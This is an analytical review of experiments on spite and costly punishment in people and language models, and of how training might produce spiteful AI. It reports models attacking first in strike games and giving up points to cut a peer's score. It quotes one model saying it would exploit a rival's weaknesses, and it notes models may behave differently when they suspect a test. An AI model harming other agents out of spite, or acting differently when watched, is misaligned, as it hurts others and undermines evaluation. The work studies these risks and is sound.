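People sometimes pay to destroy a stranger's money, even though they gain nothing and the stranger has done them no harm. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a joy-of-destruction experiment on language models, so it is unknown whether they would do the same. In the nearest experiments, some models gave up points to lower another model's score and others attacked first, but competition or fear could explain those choices as well as spite could.

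### How often people destroy

The 30% average that Jeon and Mago cite covers experiments with very different results. In Abbink and Sadrieh's original game, destruction was free and people played several rounds. They destroyed earnings in 8.5% of cases in the open version, where the victim would know who was responsible, and in nearly 40% in the hidden version, where the victim might blame chance. The rate fell over time in the open version but stayed level in the hidden one. In a 2011 experiment by Abbink and Herrmann, where people played once and paid a fifth of the damage they caused, 10% destroyed earnings in the open version and 25.8% in the hidden one.

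Abbink and Herrmann also asked players what they expected the other player to do. Of those who destroyed money, 56.3% in the hidden version and 85.7% in the open one expected the other player to do the same. They may have acted out of fear, but spiteful people may also assume that others are spiteful.

In one-sided games, the victim can't strike back, so the other player has no attack to fear. Results from these games are mixed. Abbink and de Haan let players pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and disable the partner for the rest of the game. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players could do this and zero when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar drop in attacks, from about half to 4%. When players were given the option to defend themselves, most of those who had struck first chose it instead.

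Two other one-sided experiments found more destruction. The rate was 15.5% in one by Kessler and colleagues and about 11% in one by Jeon, Mago and Chowdhury. Destruction was free in the second experiment, so some players may have chosen it out of curiosity.

Circumstances also affect how often people destroy earnings. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, the destruction rate rose from about 4% to 13% when people decided in groups. Among Namibian herders, 40% of those from areas with poor grazing destroyed earnings, compared with 23.3% of those from better areas. In another experiment, 22% of participants destroyed earnings, but none of those who had hugged beforehand did. A model that destroyed earnings in 10% of trials would therefore exceed the human rate in some experiments and fall below it in others.

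### Separating spite from the other motives

Written out, Jeon and Mago's five-part formula shows what each version of the game can reveal. Let d be 1 if a player destroys and 0 if she doesn't, and let D be the same for the other player. Her satisfaction is

U = (E − c·d − L·D) + s + a·d + b·h·d + r·d

The part in brackets is her money: her endowment E, minus the price c of destroying, minus the loss L if the other player destroys. The term s is for how her money compares with his, a and b are the two pleasures that make up spite (in the act itself and in each dollar of damage h), and r is her wish to retaliate. (Jeon and Mago write α and β for a and b, but these are not the envy and guilt parameters.)

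Suppose each player has $10 and only she can act, paying $1 to destroy $5. Destroying leaves her with $9 and him with $5. If s follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula and g is her guilt parameter, she destroys only when

a + 5b > 1 + 4g

The 1 is the dollar she pays, and 4g is her discomfort at finishing $4 ahead. The retaliation term is zero because he has not acted and cannot act. A player who dislikes inequality therefore has an extra reason not to destroy his earnings.

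In a money-burning game where one player has $10 and another has $15, the first player might be able to pay $1 to cut the other's earnings to $11. She would then be $2 behind instead of $5, so she will pay if her envy parameter is above 1/3, even if she has no spite. Nunnari and Pozzi found an average of 0.47 for people, which is high enough for her to pay.

Fear can also lead a player to destroy the other's earnings. Suppose both players start with $10 and both can destroy. If she is sure that he will, leaving his money alone gives her $5 and him $9, while destroying leaves both with $4. Destroying does not protect her own money, but it keeps her from finishing behind. With average human envy and guilt (0.47 and 0.33), she destroys if she thinks the chance that he will is above 72.5%. Players have even more reason to destroy in Abbink and de Haan's game, because striking first also protects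 their own earnings.

### A dictator who can leave both players with nothing

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) includes one choice that comes close to a destruction test. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek played dictator games from a 2002 experiment by Charness and Rabin, 100 times each. In one game, the dictator can take 200 and let the other player have 800, or leave both with nothing.

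In a dictator game run by Charness and Rabin, the dictator could take 200 and let the other player have 800, or leave both with nothing. Leaving both with nothing costs the dictator 200 and the other player 800, the same as rejecting a 20% offer in the ultimatum game. But the other player hasn't made an unfair offer, so the dictator has nothing to retaliate against. All of the subjects took the 200.

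Horton and colleagues call this game "spiteful", but a dictator could also choose the outcome that leaves both players with nothing because it is equal. To test this, they told the models to care only about fairness between the players, but Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek still did not choose the equal outcome. Without such instructions, Llama tended to maximise its own payoff across the games, and the other three models tended to maximise the total. Either tendency would lead a model to take the 200.

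In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, some small Qwen models fined generous players. This is another possible sign of spite, though a misunderstanding may explain it.

### Attacking first

Goto (2025), in *Measuring AI Sociality*, had eight models play a pre-emptive strike game. Each model named a second between 0 and 100 at which to attack, or answered 101 to stay peaceful. A player who attacked first received 1,400 points and the victim received 500. If neither attacked, both received 1,500. Each model played 5,000 games against a supposed human and 5,000 against a supposed AI.

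An attack costs the attacker 100 points and destroys 1,000 of the opponent's, so it would appeal to a player who is spiteful or who fears being attacked. If the opponent attacks with probability p, staying peaceful earns 1,500 − 1,000p points on average. Attacking immediately earns 1,400, which is more when p is above 10%.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever attacked a human opponent. GPT-3.5 attacked after about 40 seconds on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to attack both human and AI opponents immediately, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked AI opponents almost immediately. The other two models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

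We can't tell from the averages how often a model attacked. GPT-3.5 would average about 40 seconds if it always attacked at 40 seconds, but also if it attacked immediately in 60% of runs and never in the rest. Goto fairly describes the game as a measure of preventive aggression. In Simunovic and colleagues' experiment with people, making the game one-sided cut the attack rate to 4%, but Goto's experiment had no one-sided version. Goto also didn't ask the models how likely they thought an attack was, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have trusted other AIs less.

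*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini in a repeated game where attacking was even more tempting. In each period, two agents chose between "attack" and "do nothing", and the game ended when either attacked. An agent did best by attacking while the other did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the other attacked. Of the 80 games, 65% ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period.

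The share fell to 42.5% when the agents could message each other and rose to 100% when they knew which period would be the last. Those changes make sense if the agents were weighing risks and gains, since a purely spiteful agent would attack in every version. In the basic game, the agents' written reasoning was split between striking first as a precaution and trying to keep the peace. Attackers could also gain from attacking, so the game can't be used to detect spite.

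### Giving up points to beat another model

The points game in *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of malice in models. The eight models were GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen 3 model whose size the paper gives inconsistently.

A model chose one of four options, each of which gave points to that model and to another. The researchers then told it whether it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it which option the other model had supposedly picked and let it change again. They ran all 16 combinations of the four status cues and the other model's four possible choices, for 56 pairings of models with each of three payoff tables.

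The three payoff tables are below. Each cell gives the model's own points, the peer's points and, in brackets, the model's lead.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 7 (−2) | 5, 9 (−4) |
| B | 4, 2 (+2) | 4, 1 (+3) | 4, 1 (+3) |
| C | 1, −1 (+2) | 2, −2 (+4) | 1, −2 (+3) |
| D | −3, −5 (+2) | −1, −6 (+5) | −3, −4 (+1) |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive model. With the "increasing" table, it switched to options that greatly reduced the peer's points, even when it lost points itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 always chose B with the first two tables, and Mistral Small reliably chose B too. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to the peer's moves, and Grok-3-mini mostly maximised its own points.

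#### What option B can and can't show

Suppose a player values each option at its own points minus k times the peer's points. A larger k means a stronger wish for the peer to have less. In the "increasing" table, the four options are worth 5 − 7k, 4 − k, 2 + 2k and −1 + 6k.

A player with k = 0 chooses A. B becomes the best option when k passes 1/6, because the player gives up one point to take six from the peer. C becomes best when k passes 2/3, and D when k passes 3/4. A model that always chooses B could therefore have any k between 1/6 and 2/3.

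It might also have no such preference. A model that is only trying to finish ahead will choose B, because B puts it ahead at the smallest loss of its own points. A model with enough envy and little guilt will also choose B. For example, with an envy parameter of 1 and a guilt parameter of 0.25, A is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and B is worth 4 − 0.75 = 3.25. GPT-5-mini gave this kind of explanation for choosing B with the "constant" table, saying that A would have given it one more point but left it behind the other model.

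Choosing C or D is better evidence of a wish to harm. A model that moves from B to C in the "increasing" table gives up two points to take three from a peer it is already beating, which envy can't explain. But a model that has just learned it is far behind might be trying to build a bigger lead in this round to catch up, and one that has just seen the peer choose D might be retaliating.

The "constant" table happens to contain a cleaner comparison, because B, C and D all give the same lead. Anyone who only wants to be ahead should choose B and keep the extra points. Moving from B to D takes seven points from both the player and the peer and changes nothing else, so D is better than B only if k is above 1. C is not the single best option for any k.

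Ramamoorthy and colleagues' main example of "spite-driven" behaviour is a Qwen3-30B transcript in which the model switched from option A to option C after an aggressive move by the peer. The model gave up four points, and the peer's score fell by eight. It could have had the same lead over the peer by choosing B and giving up only one point. Either the model chose C to hurt the peer more than the lead required, presumably in retaliation for the aggressive move, or it compared the options badly.

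In a second transcript, a model that the paper calls DeepSeek-Chat chose to lose three points while the peer lost four, and mistakenly described the one-point difference as being in the peer's favour.

#### Problems with the tables and the score

The tables don't match the paper's descriptions. In the "constant" table, A leaves the model two points behind and the others put it two ahead, so the gap isn't constant. In the "increasing" table, the model's lead grows from −2 to +5 as its own points fall from 5 to −1, so earning more points conflicts with widening the lead. The paper says the two go together. In the "decreasing" table, going from D to C raises both the model's points and its lead, although the table is supposed to make a model trade its lead for points.

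The envy score has three parts, each from 0 to 1. "Self-first" is supposed to measure how much a model prioritises its own points, but its formula gives 0 to a model that takes the most points it can and 1 to a model that takes the fewest. "Gap-focus" measures the size of the model's lead over its peer, and "peer-reduce" measures how few points the peer gets.

All three parts depend on both the table and the choice. A model that always chooses B gets these scores under the paper's formulas.

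| Table | Self-first | Gap-focus | Peer-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Constant gap" | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| "Increasing gap" | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| "Decreasing gap" | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that interest in relative advantage declined with the second table and recovered with the third, and that competition peaked with the third. A model that never changed its choice would produce both patterns. The researchers also interpret the drop in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and DeepSeek-V3's gap-focus scores as the models caring less about their lead, although both still chose B.

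Like the score, the labels are inconsistent. The paper calls Mistral Small cooperative and fair for choosing B, but when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 choose B, it suggests that their ethical language may be masking competitiveness. Calling B fair is also odd, since A gives both models more points.

The prompt gave the model a reason to compete. It described a 100-point evaluation alongside another model, and later turns showed whether the model was winning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet justified B partly by saying that a modest lead was reasonable in a competitive evaluation. Testing whether a model cares about its lead without such a prompt would have required running the same tables with no evaluation, no status cues and no move by the peer.

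The researchers also gave a similar set of models four envy questionnaires adapted from ones for people. In one answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash called it "infuriating" to be less intelligent than GPT-5-mini and wrote that it would look for weaknesses to exploit. Yet the paper describes the same model as mechanically optimising its payoff in the points game. The questionnaire item already described being outdone as "hard to bear", so the model may have done little more than continue that theme.

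### People who burn the earnings of AI users

People do burn the earnings of other people who use language models. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) paid workers 20 pence for each of five pictures in which they correctly counted an emoji. Some workers had no help, and others could press a button to see the right answer from Google's Gemini.

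Another 491 people, from a representative British sample, then decided how much of these workers' bonuses to destroy, and the workers couldn't retaliate. Each had 40 tokens worth a penny apiece, and every token spent destroyed five of the worker's 100. They made 13 decisions covering every level of use, knowing that one would count.

On average, people destroyed 9.8% of the bonus of a worker who had no access to the model. They destroyed 13.7% if the worker had used it for one picture and 35.8% if the worker had used it for all five. The median in the last case was 20%, so a minority who destroyed far more raised the average.

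All the workers in these comparisons had counted every picture correctly and earned the same £1, so dislike of unequal pay can't explain why heavy users lost more. People also burned more when they rated the users as lazy, which suggests they were punishing what they saw as a shortcut. But each person saw all six levels of use, which may have encouraged them to burn more for heavier use.

Some workers had to report their own use of the model. People burned 11.5% of the bonus of workers who said they hadn't used it, compared with 9.7% when they could see that a worker hadn't. Niszczota and Grützner attribute the difference to suspicion, but it is small, and the self-declared non-users did not lose significantly more than workers who had no access to the model. At the highest level of use, workers who reported it themselves lost 32.3%, slightly less than those whose use was visible.

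The 9.8% figure comes closest to measuring spite, because those workers had taken no shortcut. But a worker had 100 tokens and the decider only 40. If deciders compared tokens, each token they spent narrowed the gap by four, so an envy parameter above 1/4 would be enough to make them burn. If they compared total pay, they were ahead, with £2.65 to the worker's £2.00, so envy would give them no reason to burn.

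### What a test of spite in models would need

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI systems, defines spite as an intrinsic preference for frustrating others' preferences. It lists concrete tests for spite as future work, and the games that economists run with people provide most of what those tests need.

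The basic version would give the model and one other player $10 each. Only the model could pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other player's money, and it could do so only once. The other player would have done nothing and would never learn who was responsible. Li and Shirado's third-party game already has most of a suitable prompt. It lets a player give up six points to remove 30 from another player, so a researcher would only need to delete the theft and leave everyone with 100 points. In their second-party game, both players can remove points at the same time, so the researcher would also have to remove the partner's option.

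Destruction in this basic version could still have several causes. Each treatment below changes one feature of it.

| Change | What a different destruction rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| The other player can destroy too | Fear of attack, or retaliation in advance |
| The other player first receives an undeserved $5 | Inequity aversion, or protest at the procedure |
| The other player first harms the model | Retaliation |
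| The other player learns who was responsible | Concern about how the act looks |
| Destroying $5 costs $5 | A wish to be ahead, or sensitivity to the price |
| The prompt describes a contest | A wish to win |
| The options have neutral names | A response to words such as "destroy" |

The $5 price matters because a model that likes being ahead would also destroy in the basic version, where paying $1 turns a tie into a $4 lead. When destroying $5 costs $5, both players lose the same amount, so neither gets ahead. Only a player who enjoys the act or the damage enough to give up $5 would destroy. This treatment would not detect mild spite, and Jeon and Mago found only one human experiment that priced destruction so high. A researcher could also run it with smaller amounts, such as $1 to destroy $1, to see whether price alone explains a drop in destruction.

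A separate measure of competitiveness would help to interpret the results. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a standard task in which a player chooses among nine divisions of points, six times over. The average points for oneself and for the other player, each minus 50, give an angle:

angle = arctan((other − 50) / (self − 50))

A player who averages 100 for herself and 50 for the other player scores 0°, which counts as individualistic. A player who averages 85 for herself and 15 for the other scores −45°, well below the task's −12.04° cutoff for competitive players. Spite would be a poor explanation for destroying earnings if only competitive models did so in the basic version, and they stopped when it no longer gave them a lead.

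Experiments would also need to let the model spend the same dollar harmlessly. In one treatment, it could pay $1 to add $5 to the other player's money. In another, it could pay $1 to change nothing. A model that paid in both of these treatments, and also paid to destroy the other player's money, would probably be picking whichever option involved doing something, as bored people seem to do in the laboratory. The researcher should also randomise the order of the options and first check that the model can work out both players' payoffs.

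Players need to start with equal endowments. Cook and colleagues found that most models favour equal splits, so these models might otherwise burn a richer player's money just to reduce the inequality.

Asking a model why it destroyed another player's earnings would be a weak substitute for these treatments. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had Gemma 4 12B explain why an employee had reported colleagues for misleading customers, or had kept quiet about it. The model gave a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues as the motive in at most 1% of its answers, while people did so in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs. When the story mentioned a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%.

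In Wu and Shi's study, the model judged somebody else's motives, so the result doesn't show how it would explain its own. The result suggests that a model may predict less malice from a stranger than a person would. In a two-sided game, it might then destroy less often simply because it predicts fewer attacks. Researchers should therefore ask the model, in separate trials, how likely an attack is.

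Spite, defined as frustrating somebody's preferences, also requires a victim who has preferences. If the other player exists only in the prompt, or is a program collecting points, a model could reasonably treat destroying the points as harmless. Niszczota and Grützner's design avoids this problem because the victims were real workers with real bonuses. A researcher could give a model the same 40 tokens and the same instructions, tell it truthfully that its choice would set a worker's pay, and compare the result with the 9.8% that people burned.

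Any design would need many wordings, not just many repetitions. If a model destroyed nothing in a hundred differently worded versions, each run once, its average rate of destruction across such versions would probably be below 3%, which is lower than people's rate in most of the one-sided games.

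## Whether these dispositions come from human text

A language model that rejects a low offer may be imitating people, recalling published experiments, or behaving as the assistant its developer trained it to be. There is some evidence for each explanation, but most of it concerns cooperation and very little concerns costly punishment.

### What each explanation predicts

If models imitate people, they have learned from stories, arguments and news reports that people who feel cheated often retaliate or refuse to deal. The models should then do the same, even in situations that no economist has studied. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, should already behave this way.

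Models may have learned from papers and textbooks that responders turn down offers below a fifth or a third of the money. If they are recalling these experiments, they should act like people in famous games but not in new or disguised ones. They should also repeat the published result even when different payoffs make it a bad choice.

Developers also train assistant models to give answers that human raters approve of, and raters may prefer fair and cooperative ones. If this training produces these dispositions, a base model should behave differently from its instruction-tuned version, and models from different developers should also behave differently.

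| Comparison | Imitation of people | Recall of experiments | Assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | Base model already behaves this way | Base model already does, in famous games | Behaviour appears or changes with tuning |
| Famous game and a new or disguised one | Similar behaviour in both | Human-like behaviour only in the famous one | Similar behaviour in both |
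| Same game with different payoffs | Choices shift as people's would | Choices stay near the published result | No clear prediction |
| Successive versions from one developer | Little change | Little change | Possibly large changes |

Human text and assistant training could both shape these dispositions. A model could learn from human writing that people refuse low offers, and assistant training could then make it more or less likely to refuse such offers itself. Developers also change the training text and the size of their models between versions, so a difference in behavior between two versions needn't come from assistant training.

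### Before and after assistant training

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 at six sizes. In a public goods game without fines, the instruction-tuned versions contributed more in the first round, and the reported coefficients seem to imply a gap of about five of the 20 tokens. Model size, temperature, numerical precision and wording each had a smaller effect on first-round contributions. Teo suggests that instruction tuning brings out a cooperative starting assumption.

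The prompts may explain some of the gap. Teo asked the instruction-tuned models how many tokens they would put in, but gave the base models an unfinished sentence about what participant P1 places. The result also can't be extended to punishment, because Teo reports contributions in games with fines only for instruction-tuned models.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with 120 pairs of models and 10,050 human decisions. In one of the games, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value each round, and both got nothing if they never agreed. For each offer that a person had accepted or rejected, the researchers looked up the probabilities a model gave to the two answers, then calculated how closely each model's probabilities tracked what people did.

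The base model matched people's behavior more closely than the instruction-tuned model in 75 of 79 usable comparisons in this bargaining game, and in 213 of 235 across four kinds of repeated game. The instruction-tuned model was closer on first-round bargaining decisions, by 61 comparisons to 32, but the base model was closer from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Instruction-tuned models were also closer in one-shot games with two options for each player, in 57 of 71 comparisons.

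Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training teaches models how people think one should behave, at the expense of how people actually behave. Once two people have played together, they retaliate and return favours in ways that raters might not endorse.

This is good evidence that base models learn from text how people respond to earlier treatment. They are unlikely to be recalling published results, because each bargaining dialogue was different. The evidence that assistant training makes a model less vengeful is weaker. The correlation measures whether a model's probability of accepting rises and falls with people's choices and ignores its overall level, so an instruction-tuned model could correlate poorly with people's choices even if it rejected more offers than they did. Most rejections in this game also led to a counteroffer, so they were partly haggling.

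Shapira and colleagues treat the probabilities as predictions about people, not as the model's own play. The two are close in practice because the main prompt put the model in the participant's role and had it complete the decision. Explicitly asking what a human would do made little difference.

In Chan and colleagues' stories about unfair offers, by contrast, larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to recommend rejecting a stingy offer, but only if they were instruction-tuned. Assistant training may therefore strengthen the rule of refusing unfair offers while weakening the habit of responding to a particular opponent's past behavior. To test this, researchers could have the same pairs of models play a one-shot ultimatum game, a third-party punishment game and a repeated game with fines.

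### Cooperation across developers and versions

The largest comparison of developers is Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 well-known games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They played five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The other nine, all frontier models, played only the programs, once per combination.

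Affonso averaged each model's cooperation rate over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The averages ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows some of the models, with their chance of cooperating after the other player had cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After cooperation | After defection |
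|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
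| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next, and Google's Flash models became more so. These models all faced the same kinds of opponents, so the opposite trends are fairly convincing. (Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That can't be right, since GPT-4o Mini already defected about half the time. The 33-fold figure is the drop in *cooperation* from GPT-4o Mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano.)

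The trends don't extend to each company's larger models. GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than GPT-5.3 (23.0%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (56.2%).

Comparing frontier models with cheaper ones is riskier, because they faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of previous rounds, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and responded as it did in the table, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%. That could account for up to 14 points of the 32-point gap between them. This estimate is rough because some opponents copied the model's moves, so Opus caused part of the cooperation it met.

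The last two columns of the table reduce this problem because they compare responses to the same kind of move. A model's retaliation rate is 100% minus the last column, but a high rate alone doesn't show that the model is reacting to defection. GPT-5 Nano defected after 99% of defections, but also after 98% of cooperative moves. Claude Opus 4.6 defected after about 95% of defections and only 7% of cooperative moves, so it was clearly responding to the other player. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation.

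Affonso calls the three Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to a player who never forgives a defection. These figures don't justify that label, because they only measure how a model responds to the previous round. Tit-for-tat would also score zero after a defection, yet it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. The retaliation isn't costly punishment either, because defecting earned a player more in that round of the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other player did.

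Affonso included both the ultimatum game and third-party punishment, and listed the rejection rate among the measures. However, neither the paper nor its supplement gives rates of rejection or third-party punishment for any model. Other researchers could calculate these rates from the individual decisions, which Affonso has published. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

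#### What the differences say about training

The models played much more alike in coordination games than in cooperation games. Affonso attributes the similarity to the text that all developers use, and the differences in cooperation to each developer's later training. Imitation or recall alone do not easily explain the differences, since companies that train on much of the same public text produced both the most and the least cooperative models. Successive releases can differ just as sharply. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them.

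Still, Affonso's design can't identify the cause, as the paper acknowledges. Developers change the data, size and architecture of their models as well as the assistant training, and seldom publish the details. Affonso also argues that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size or generation. That is doubtful for OpenAI, whose models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%.

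Reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause, at least in models where it can be turned on or off. With thinking enabled, cooperation fell from 39.8% to 39.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Li and Shirado found much larger drops for some models, so the effect also depends on the model and the game.

### Recalling an answer or working one out

Changing the payoffs of a famous game can show whether a model is repeating a published result. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game and 12 small open-weight models. In the changed version, a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so she should refuse anything lower. Bin Tareaf gave each model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points, so the results did not depend on what proposers offered.

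Offers between about 30 and 40 points are the most informative. A model that copies the usual human threshold would accept 37 points, while one that maximizes its payoff would reject the offer and take 40.

The only reasoning model, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. The highest offer Qwen3-14B rejected rose from 25 to 33, still short of 40. Two models moved in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40.

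(Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as another model that fell short. But its threshold rose from 33 to 40, and a responder offered exactly 40 gets the same amount either way. It may have followed the payoffs as well as the DeepSeek model did.)

Bin Tareaf's main example of recall is Qwen3-32B. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but in the changed version, where rejection paid, it rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a memorised human threshold. That is possible, but a memorised threshold should also have appeared in the ordinary game, which is the one it applies to. The model distinguished between offers only when rejection paid, which suggests that it was responding to the payoffs, though badly.

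Qwen3-32B's play in the prisoner's dilemma is better evidence of recall. In the ordinary repeated game, defecting in the last round is a textbook move. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more than defecting, even in the last round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but still defected in 32% of last rounds.

#### A response to the type of game

Teo argues that models retrieve a response to a *type* of game instead of reasoning from the details of the one they are playing. He draws on "level-k" theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. In a game where the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, a player who assumes that the others guess 50 on average should guess 33, and a player who goes one step further and expects the others to guess 33 should guess 22. Teo proposes that a model's size largely determines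 its level, which stays the same throughout a repeated game.

The main evidence comes from two public goods games, one lasting ten rounds and the other with an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens in the open-ended game, where players have more time to benefit from cooperation. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at every temperature but one. The smaller models and all the base models responded to neither the open-ended format nor the announcement. Teo concludes that the largest model had linked open-ended games with cooperation, but did not work backwards from the last round.

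A model might also understand that defecting is safe in the last round and cooperate anyway. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round and cited fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it didn't reason backward from the last round.

Teo also points out that the models, unlike people, didn't cut their contributions over the ten rounds. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people cut back partly in response to group members who give less than they do. Four copies of one model are likely to contribute similar amounts, so even a model that adjusts to the others may have little reason to change.

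Some larger models do defect at the end. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47% to 1.5%. Teo suggests that models may acquire backward reasoning above 32 billion parameters. They may instead have learned that players defect in last rounds, as Qwen3-32B apparently had. Testing these models on Bin Tareaf's version, in which a player never gains by defecting, would help show which explanation is right.

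Researchers can also attribute too much to recall. Bin Tareaf had groups of 24 copies of a model try to agree on one of ten names, as people do in experiments on how conventions form. Six models agreed at the earliest point the test could detect, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they were reproducing a known result. But every copy had read the names in the same order, and in the five cases with full records they had all picked the first name on the list. When each copy received the names in its own order, those five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

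### When a model recognises the experiment

A model that recognises a famous game may behave differently in it than in a similar situation in real use. For example, both Llama 4 models stopped giving money away when Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game as a currency trade.

Bin Tareaf asked models, outside the games, whether they could identify an experiment from its instructions. Their answers predicted none of their behaviour in the games, so a model's ability to name a game is a poor guide to whether it will play as people do. This doesn't rule out recall, because a model can continue a familiar pattern without being able to name its source, or name a game without using what it knows about it.

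A separate problem is that a model might suspect it is being tested, even in a game it has never seen. This suspicion could make it act more fairly because it expects someone to grade its answer, or destroy points more readily because it assumes that nobody will lose anything. None of these experiments measured this suspicion while the model was playing.

Using new games makes it less likely that a model will recognize the game it is playing. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generate games automatically in *GENSTRAT*. They argue that results from a fixed set of standard games don't support confident predictions about the messier settings in which people use models. Za, Panos and Čuhel also conclude, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, that current tests are of limited help in anticipating risks in use. In their study of seven frontier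 models, a model cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices matched its own as with a copy of itself. A model's behaviour therefore also depends on what it infers about the other player, and a short game description may leave out information that a real task would supply.

This objection is strongest against assuming that a model's punishment rate in a game will hold elsewhere. It is weaker against comparisons of the same model's responses to two equally recognisable versions of a prompt. If a model punishes less when the fee rises, recognising the game can't easily explain the difference. But the model might still ignore the fee in a real dispute, and Affonso lists behaviour in ordinary language with real stakes as untested.

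A more realistic test would put the same choice inside ordinary work. For example, a model handling purchases could learn that a supplier had overcharged another customer, then choose whether to spend some of its user's budget on a formal complaint. The researcher could compare its choices with those it makes in a third-party punishment game with the same costs.

### How training could produce spite

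None of the three explanations requires a model to want anyone to lose. In their 2023 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton describe four ways training could produce an AI system that does. They count vengefulness as a kind of spite if the system values harming a wrongdoer for its own sake, not just to deter further wrongdoing.

- **Commitment.** Others may give in to an agent that they expect to fight at any cost. If training rewards the resulting concessions, it may favour agents that really are willing to suffer losses in order to hurt an opponent.
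- **Competition.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, lowering the others' scores is as useful as raising one's own. An agent could come to value the harm itself.
- **Imitation.** People sometimes retaliate when it does them no good. An agent trained to copy them, or to satisfy preferences inferred from their behaviour, could learn to value retaliation.
- **Faulty generalisation.** Agents may learn to cooperate under the threat of a very harsh punishment. If nobody breaks the rules during training, nobody carries out the threat, and training never corrects its harshness.

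Macé and colleagues worry about spite because it makes conflict less bad for the spiteful side. Suppose systems A and B must divide 100 units. If they fight, A ends up with 40, B with 20, and the other 40 are destroyed. If each cares only about its own share, they can agree on any split that gives A between 40 and 80.

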